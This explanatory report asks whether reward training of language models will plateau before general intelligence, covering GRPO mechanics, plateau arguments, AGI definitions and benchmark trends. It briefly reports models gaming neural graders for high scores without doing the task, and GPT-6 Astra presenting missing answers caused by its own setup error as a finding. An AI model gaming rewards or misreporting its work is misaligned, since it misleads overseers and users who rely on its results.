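# Will training on automatic rewards level off before general intelligence?

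## How language models are trained with automatic rewards

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Developers train such a model in two main phases. They first train it to predict enormous quantities of existing text. Then they have it attempt tasks that another program can score, such as math problems with known answers, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely. This second phase is a kind of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. Researchers call this phase reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), or reward training for short.

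Much of the progress in language models since late 2024 has come from reward training, and researchers disagree about how far it can go. Some expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Others expect it to level off before that. Arguments on both sides depend on how the training works, often on small details.

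### The base model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first phase, pre-training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes starting from a model with 671 billion parameters, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens for the larger of the two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

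This phase produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but has been trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions and counted how often each one answered. DeepSeek's answered least often until the researchers added a short preamble to each question describing a conversation between a user and an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time without the preamble, so the researchers suspected that Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in pre-training. Many academic experiments on reward training start from Qwen2.5, so this possibility matters when interpreting their results.

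Most developers add some steps before reward training. Xiaomi continued training its model on records of software agents at work, then ran a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for an experimental model, R1-Zero, to test reward training on its own.

### One training step

The scorer can be very simple. For DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions, a program compared the model's final answer with the reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For 17,000 programming problems, a computer ran the model's code against hidden test cases. Multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles made up most of the remaining reasoning tasks. In *What is RLVR?*, a reference book on the method, Kyars also includes formal validation, such as a proof checker accepting or rejecting a proof. None of these checks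 looks at how the model reached its result. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks trained as graders for reasoning tasks, because models under training found ways to get high scores from them without doing the task well.

Computer tasks need a training environment, a simulated workplace with a built-in scorer. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the example of a software project with a missing feature. A thousand agents each get a copy of the project and try to add the feature.

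What happens next is easiest to follow in the recipe that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task. They differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. The scorer gives every attempt a reward r, and the procedure converts the rewards into normalized scores, which the literature calls advantages:

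normalized score = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43. A correct attempt therefore scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73 and a wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. The same arithmetic for other results gives:

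| Correct attempts out of 8 | Average | Standard deviation | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no signal | none |

The procedure then applies each attempt's score to every token in it. Tokens from the two correct attempts become more probable in the contexts where they appeared, and tokens from the six wrong ones become less probable. The score does not identify which steps in the reasoning were good, so even an excellent first half becomes less probable if the attempt ends in a wrong answer. The method still works because, over many attempts, useful steps appear more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones.

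To keep each training step small, the algorithm stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, commonly 20%. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one step, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. ByteDance's team raised the limit on increases to 28%, and the model's attempts stayed more varied.

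Dividing by the standard deviation also has the side effect of giving extra weight to very hard and very easy tasks. It multiplies the raw differences by 2 when half the attempts succeed and by 3 when only one in eight does. Liu and colleagues drop the division from the formula, so the two correct attempts in the example would score +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25.

### When every attempt fails

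If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the average, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward training cannot improve a base model on a problem the model never answers correctly. To judge whether a base model was ready for reward training, they measured how often eight attempts included at least one success (a statistic called pass@8).

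The usual remedy is to discard such groups. The *DAPO* recipe keeps drawing tasks until it has filled the batch with groups that have mixed results. In ByteDance's experiment, adding this filter to the other fixes raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, from 42% to 50%. The share of tasks that the model always solved also kept growing during training, so a fixed set of tasks provides less signal as the model improves.

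Filtering saves computation, but it doesn't help with hard tasks. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time, and the filter will discard the group. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the ByteDance recipe for this, arguing that it biases training toward problems of middling difficulty. The paper proposes adapting the sampling to each problem instead of using one group size for all. At one success in a hundred, 256 attempts would all fail only about 8% of the time, but they would take 16 times as much computation. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a helper model that has already been through reward training. In one attempt out of each group of 16, the helper replaces tokens where its predictions differ strongly from the learner's. This speeds up training, but the helper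 has to be trained first.

None of these methods creates a training signal on tasks where the model's chance of success is effectively zero, so developers have to supply tasks the current model sometimes solves or find a way to give partial credit.

### Why the reasoning gets longer

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and reward training tends to lengthen it. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so longer working gives it more computation before it answers. Attempts in which the model checks a result or abandons a bad approach are also more often correct. These attempts receive positive scores, so training raises the probability of the tokens that begin such passages. The basic reward does not penalize length.

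DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known case. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its responses grew steadily longer. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and response length both jumped at that step. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" as it reconsidered its working.

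Some of the lengthening may be a side effect of the formula. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has its −0.58 spread into a penalty of 0.00058 per token, but one of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of that per token, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the length term along with the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer and reasoning performance held up. They also found expressions of self-correction in DeepSeek's base model before any reward training. These were more frequent in R1-Zero, but answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, now treats rising length without rising accuracy as a symptom to fix. Length alone is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning, though the jump in R1-Zero's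 accuracy under the higher limit suggests that some of the extra text helped.

The gains from training are tied to inference compute, the computing power a model spends while answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, showed that accuracy on AIME rose with both the computation spent on reinforcement learning and the computation spent on each answer. o1 was right 74% of the time with a single answer, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 answers. A higher score after reward training can therefore reflect better use of each token, more tokens, or both. Only the extra tokens increase what the user pays for each question.

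### From o1 to the present

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but did not publish the details of its training. Two months later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name RLVR. This openly published recipe from the Allen Institute for AI used the method as a last stage for skills such as mathematics and following precise instructions. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with its formula and many of the training settings, so others could build on them. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) reports that essentially every major developer followed with its own reasoning model. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called RLVR the new major stage of training. He also observed, in another passage Willison quotes, that it used computing power originally meant for pre-training, with models staying about the same size and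 their reinforcement-learning runs growing much longer.

Training still uses the same basic step, but on a much larger scale. Each R1-Zero step used 512 attempts. Each step in *MiMo-V2.6*, from October 2026, uses about 25,000 (16 at each of 1,568 tasks), and an attempt averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. One step processes at least 80 times as many tokens as an R1-Zero step would have if every attempt had reached the maximum length. Reward training of the larger MiMo model cost $2.6 million, of which 44% went to generating the attempts, 44% to updating the model, and the rest to grading.

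The tasks have also changed. In early 2025, DeepSeek had done little reward training on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and R1 was not much better at it than its predecessor. Xiaomi trains on whole software projects, office workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity. It lets slow attempts carry over from one training step to the next so they don't delay the rest. During this training, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi also uses a grader that compares the attempts in a group and gives more credit to the better passing solutions.

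### The laboratories' bet

In June 2026 Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, described the bet behind this spending, which is that if developers train models on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments, "we'll basically have built AGI". The tasks are mainly meant to teach general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Models are then supposed to apply these skills to work that no environment covered.

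Patel also sets out how optimists answer two objections. The first is that models in training are, by Patel's estimate, about a millionth as sample efficient as people, so they need far more experience for the same improvement. Optimists reply that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so the important measure is how quickly a model learns within a session, which has been improving. The second objection is that today's models keep no lasting memory of their work in their parameters. Optimists reply that a model might not need this memory if its context window, the text it can draw on at one time, could hold six months of experience on a job. They expect more training to overcome both weaknesses, much as larger language models overcame the old research problems of language processing. Patel doubts that reward training will be enough by itself, but considers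 the effect of raising laboratories' spending on environments from billions of dollars to a trillion an open empirical question.

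## What a plateau short of general intelligence would be

Researchers who expect reward training to fall short of AGI often say that language models will plateau. They use the word for at least three different predictions:

- Scores stop rising, even on the tasks that developers train for.
- Scores keep rising, but the remaining gains cost more than anyone can pay.
- Scores keep rising on some tasks, perhaps without limit, and stay poor on others that general intelligence requires.

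A year of rising benchmark scores is good evidence that progress has not stopped completely. It is weak evidence about cost unless developers also publish what they spent to achieve the gains, and no evidence about neglected tasks unless the benchmarks include them.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used a term with this ambiguity. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes used "LLM plateau-ist" for someone who thinks that large language models (LLMs) will level off before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction that withdrew the word but kept the view. Chess engines show no sign of a plateau, since the 2026 version of Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. Yet no chess engine is going to take over the world. Byrnes now claims that language models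 may or may not keep improving at some things, but will always be bad at certain others that are important enough to keep them from transforming the world.

Byrnes allows one sense in which "plateau" would still fit. Suppose half of a test is chess puzzles and half is sports trivia. A chess engine that can't answer trivia will level off near 50%, however strong its chess becomes. It scores 40% when it solves 80% of the puzzles and 49.5% when it solves 99%, after which further progress in chess can add at most half a point. The level of the plateau depends on the mix of questions. With nine chess puzzles for every trivia question, the same engine would level off near 90%, and someone who saw only the total score might think it had little left to improve.

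A footnote to the 2023 post offers a weaker version of the claim, in which language models slow down so much that some other kind of AI becomes transformative first. That is closer to the prediction about cost. The post also separates two reasons for expecting a plateau: some people think language models have the wrong design for what transformative AI would have to do, while others expect the world to run out of data or computing power too early. Byrnes mainly holds the first, theoretical view, but he has never published the full case for it, partly because he worries that doing so would speed up dangerous AI. The post is therefore useful as a statement of the position but gives almost no evidence for it.

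No one has found a limit either. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recommended wide margins of error because language models had shown no signs of slowing down, but something could still turn out harder than expected and stop them.

### What counts as a current method

A ceiling is a level of performance that a method does not pass however much developers scale it up, so any claim about a ceiling depends on what counts as the method. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed this out in 2023. The claim that a larger copy of the existing system will never reach AGI is different from the claim that no transformer (the network design behind most language models) will get there by learning to predict text. The second claim leaves open that the same network could succeed with a different training objective. Developers now also use reward training, which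 is a different objective, so arguments about pure text prediction no longer settle much about current models.

The June 2026 correction set off a similar exchange. One reader complained of having to work out whether each of Byrnes's predictions of a plateau covered language models combined with a huge number of varied training environments. The reader argued that hardly anyone expects a text predictor alone to become AGI, and that the combination is the obvious path. The reader guessed that reinforcement learning took about 20% of training computation and imagined a future in which it took 80% or 95%, with many environments that demand long stretches of conceptual reasoning.

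Byrnes replied that by 2026 the term "LLM" already includes reward training, so future progress in LLMs means more and better environments as well as more pre-training data, parameters and inference compute. Byrnes expects all of this together to fall short of general intelligence, and counted the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus as fellow sceptics. Predicting that developers will build many more environments doesn't answer these sceptics, because they have already taken that into account.

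The laboratories are also betting on this package, so it is the sensible meaning of "current methods". It consists of pre-training followed by reward training, at any scale and in any variety of environments, with refinements such as ByteDance's changes to the GRPO formula. It excludes new ways of learning, such as one that lets a model keep improving its parameters from experience after release. The boundary is blurry, because there may be no clear break between current methods and new ones. Another participant in the exchange thought there was a fairly smooth path of design changes from today's models to dangerous AGI, which companies might follow over several years. If so, no single change will mark the end of current methods, and both camps may be able to say they were right.

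The case is harder if a language model discovers a new algorithm. One participant expected models to automate much of machine-learning research and to invent architectures and training methods very different from today's. Byrnes expects a new paradigm, and thinks it matters little for technical safety work whether people or existing AIs invent it, though it could matter for timing. Such a discovery would not prove that reward training has no ceiling.

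Reward training could level off short of general intelligence even if a system it produced discovered a successor method that led to AGI. Engineers designed the first electronic computers with pencil and paper, which are still a slow way to calculate. The laboratories' bet would still have succeeded if the discovery led to AGI. The successor counts toward the date at which AGI arrives, but not toward what reward training can do by itself.

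### Short of what?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and an early user of the term AGI, rejected this in a *Financial Times* interview, summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

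The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's scale, which has two main marks. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Legg proposes a test with two stages. The system first has to pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then search for weak points for months, and the system passes only if they find none. This second stage matters for the argument about plateaus because it looks for serious gaps that a high average score could hide.

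In September 2026 Legg still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He had earlier expected full AGI to follow three to six years after minimal AGI.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, defines AGI near the top of Legg's scale. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). One proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most people would fail that test, so a system could be a minimal AGI in Legg's sense and still be far from passing it. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year.

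The two forecasts are further apart than they look. Hassabis's dates come to roughly 2028 or 2029 for the full human range, while Legg's earlier interval would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Neither forecast depends on reward training being sufficient, so someone can expect AGI by 2029 and also expect current methods to level off first. 24matins notes in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

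In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To try to make this measurable, they split general intelligence into ten abilities from a widely used theory of human cognition and adapt tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

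| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

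The second model scored 30 points higher than the first, with 13 of those points coming from mathematics and reasoning and none from storing long-term memories. These scores are more than a year old, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5, so the table is better evidence of how progress was spread across abilities than of how capable models are now.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and this kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, interprets the standard as parity across the whole range of abilities, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for missing memory.

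An economic definition is easier to meet. An AI without long-term memory might meet OpenAI's standard if a company can arrange most paid cognitive work so that the AI doesn't need to remember the previous week. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave economic value out of their definition because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. The same model could therefore reach AGI by OpenAI's definition and plateau short of it by theirs. Legg's minimal AGI is the most useful standard for a claim about a ceiling, because a method that cannot reach it cannot reach Hassabis's full human range either.

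### The broader claim that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as means of maximizing reward. All four authors, including Sutton, worked at DeepMind. In their example, a squirrel needs only to avoid hunger, but to do that well it has to recognize good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels. In a rich enough world, maximizing a simple reward thus requires many abilities, and the choice of reward may hardly matter. Even an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and found a company.

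Their main evidence was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that received +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and no other reward. It discovered new openings in Go and learned to play safe when ahead, without a separate objective for either skill. Go is well suited to automatic rewards because the rules determine the winner and a program can play millions of games.

The thesis is nevertheless much broader than the claim that reward training will turn language models into AGI. Silver and colleagues allow rewards of any kind, including human approval. They imagine an agent that adapts continually within one complex world, whereas developers train language models on many separate tasks and then release them. They also allow for undiscovered learning algorithms and offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They doubted that learning from a fixed body of data would solve much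 beyond the problems that the data already largely solved. The 2021 thesis could therefore be true even if reward training of language models levels off, and Sutton can defend it while remaining a sceptic about language models.

Critics have disputed even the broad version. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that it is too vague to mean much, and that its defenders repeat that reward would be enough without showing it. Byrnes makes this complaint more precise in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). The thesis is trivially true if "maximizing reward" includes evolution, which selected for reproduction and eventually produced people, but Byrnes thinks it is false if it means that a brain learns everything during its lifetime from one reward signal.

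Birdsong shows why a brain needs more than one reward signal. To learn to sing well, a young bird should find better songs more rewarding. But it needs more practice when it sings badly, so practice should be more rewarding then. One signal cannot do both jobs, and birds have separate signals for the part of the brain that controls the song and the part that decides how to spend time. Byrnes adds that a brain should not train its perception on reward at all. Otherwise, someone badly frightened by a spider might learn to stop seeing spiders. Perception has to learn from prediction, because a prediction's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good.

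Language models are already trained first on prediction and then on reward. Byrnes's objection is therefore stronger against the 2021 thesis than against current practice, though reward training still adjusts the parameters learned through prediction.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to reducing every goal to a single number. Suppose a cleaning robot can work fast (10 for speed, 0 for care), work carefully (0 and 10) or compromise (4 and 4). If the designer gives speed a weight of w and care a weight of 1 − w, the fast method earns 10w, the careful one 10(1 − w), and the compromise always 4. One of the extremes always earns at least 5, so no weights make the compromise the best option, even if the owner would prefer it. Rewarding the lower of the two scores would make the compromise best and still use a single number, so the example counts mainly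 against weighted sums. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a single number cannot always represent strict priorities, such as putting safety before any amount of speed.

They accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but they have doubts about generalization. An agent that has only seen one reward has no basis for adapting when the goal changes, whereas an agent that tracks several goals separately can switch almost at once. A language model partly avoids this problem because it gets its goal from the user's instructions and is trained on many different goals. Whether that is enough for goals unlike any in training is still disputed.

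Two other criticisms concern reward as a theory of intelligence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, grants that reinforcement learning is powerful in a limited class of applications but denies that maximizing reward explains intelligence in general. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls the idea simple and fruitful, but argues that it favours selfish and short-sighted behaviour and that rewards are hard to specify in practice. Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" is the separate claim that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximize. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which it holds. None of this work measured a language model, so it cannot show where reward training will level off.

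### Four routes to a ceiling

There are four arguments for a ceiling on reward training, and any one of them could be right even if the other three were wrong.

One possible plateau depends on what the base model can already solve. A problem that the model never solves gives reward training no signal. This would produce a ceiling only if practice on easier problems also failed to bring the harder ones within reach. Otherwise, a developer could train on progressively harder tasks, using each improved model to get the first few successes on the next set.

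The argument from cost is that developers will run out of money, chips or electricity before they reach AGI, because each further improvement takes so much more computation than the last. It does not imply that any ability is impossible in principle.

The argument from coverage holds only if many important tasks lack a quick and accurate automatic score, and skill at the tasks that have one doesn't carry over to them. The optimists Patel describes can accept the first condition, because they expect skills to carry over.

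The last argument is that language models lack a way of learning that people have. People learn a job from little experience and retain what they learn, and Byrnes and Sutton each doubt that language models can acquire an equivalent ability. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows as an inefficient workaround that fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. On this view, more reward training would improve models without giving them this ability.

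| Argument | Kind of plateau it predicts | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Scores stop rising on problems beyond the base model's reach | Reward training leads to solutions that the base model could not find in any realistic number of attempts |
| Cost | Scores rise too slowly for the money spent | Cheaper training outpaces the growing cost of each gain |
| Coverage | Scores rise on checkable tasks and stay poor elsewhere | Skills carry over widely, or developers find good scorers for the remaining tasks |
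| Missing way of learning | Scores rise on short tasks, but models do not learn a job as people do | Models master unfamiliar long-term work using context alone |

A sceptic needs only one of these four arguments to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that each had a 30% chance of being right and that the chances were unrelated. The probability that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But the chances are related. If skills carry over widely, developers need fewer environments, which lowers costs, and practice on easy problems is more likely to help with hard ones. In the extreme case, where the arguments are either all right or all wrong, the probability falls to 30%. Much of the disagreement about the overall odds is therefore about how far learning on one task helps with another.

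The same reply also applies to all four arguments. A reward-trained model that falls short of AGI might still be good enough at AI research to discover a better form of pre-training, an algorithm that needs less compute, a way to score vague tasks or a method of learning on the job. Reward training could then level off without delaying AGI much.

Byrnes answers that language models will always be worse than people at the kind of research that invents a new paradigm. Byrnes expects them to help in much the same way as existing software tools and online archives of papers, without multiplying the supply of good researchers. Byrnes guesses that a new paradigm is perhaps 5 to 25 years away, but allows for much less or much more. The reply therefore can't be judged separately from the four arguments. If reward training cannot teach a model to invent a new way to learn, the model will not find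 the missing method. If it can, the other gaps may not last long.

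## What benchmark scores say about the remaining gap

Scores on most well-known tests of language models are still rising, some faster than before. But the same models do much worse when people give them ordinary work and grade the results by hand.

### The rise in scores

Humanity's Last Exam consists of about 2,500 very hard academic questions with short, known answers. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model got 8% of the full set right. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The newer model used tools and the 2025 models did not, so some of the 66-point rise may come from the tools.

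The ARC-AGI series tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. Early versions used coloured-grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%. According to MindStudio, which sells software for building AI agents, the test's organizers called this a real advance in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it does not prove general intelligence. MindStudio also points out that Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. The improvement over those models may therefore be smaller than it looks.

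Individual tests soon become too easy, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The method comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version, each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

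expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A fitting procedure finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50%, one at 164 should score 80%, and one at 178 should score 94%. Each step adds 14 points of ability, but the first raises the test score by 30 percentage points and the second by only 14. The index can therefore rise steadily while scores on an older test flatten near the top.

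Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best index score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that this is more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. Progress at Anthropic in particular may have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an outside assessment that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

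The index has no natural unit, so a score of 174 does not translate into a list of things a model can do. Small differences in score also mean little. For example, Epoch first gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and later 169. The total can also hide differences between subjects. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

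### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

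Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the calculation. Software engineers make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR combines the successful times into a geometric mean. Models attempt the same tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's original method then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

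Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. The number α reflects the model's overall strength, and β determines how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

The best models had horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

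The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks in METR's previous set had no usable human timings, so METR relied on expert estimates. The problem was worst for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When METR revised the set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

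*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the new tasks, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally mostly shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which could also change the growth rate.

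Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on the older tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

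### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time unless it was cheap to check. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. The table uses METR's formula with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6.

| Success rate | Longest task at that rate |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

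The last row is the least certain, because estimating a 99% success rate takes a very large number of attempts, and mislabelled or broken tasks can account for many of the failures. But the table shows why a model can finish some tasks that take a person several days and still need supervision on short ones. If failures are easy to detect, as with code that has good tests, a user can run the model again, but finding the error in a research report may take nearly as long as doing the work.

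The calculation also leaves out how long the model takes and counts every success equally, so a program that passes its tests but is hard to maintain can count as much as a well-written one.

Records of use inside AI companies suggest that AI performs much worse on everyday work than these horizons imply. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to the 50% threshold, but on tasks roughly a ninth as long as METR's longest horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success, where horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

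These ratios probably overstate the problem. Naam derived the benchmark figures by converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons, so errors in the conversion add to the gap. Researchers may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible or badly specified, while METR removes or repairs confusing tasks. But real work includes confusing tasks, so part of the gap is a difference in usefulness.

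### Ordinary work, graded by hand

Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own work. This test is smaller than these benchmarks but closer to a real job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 version in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

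In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored AI models' work using a rubric based on what Epoch expects from its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the models may be meeting the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

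The missing 35% can include mistakes in interpreting results, even when the code runs. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but set their token limits too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having been shown many examples of Epoch's style.

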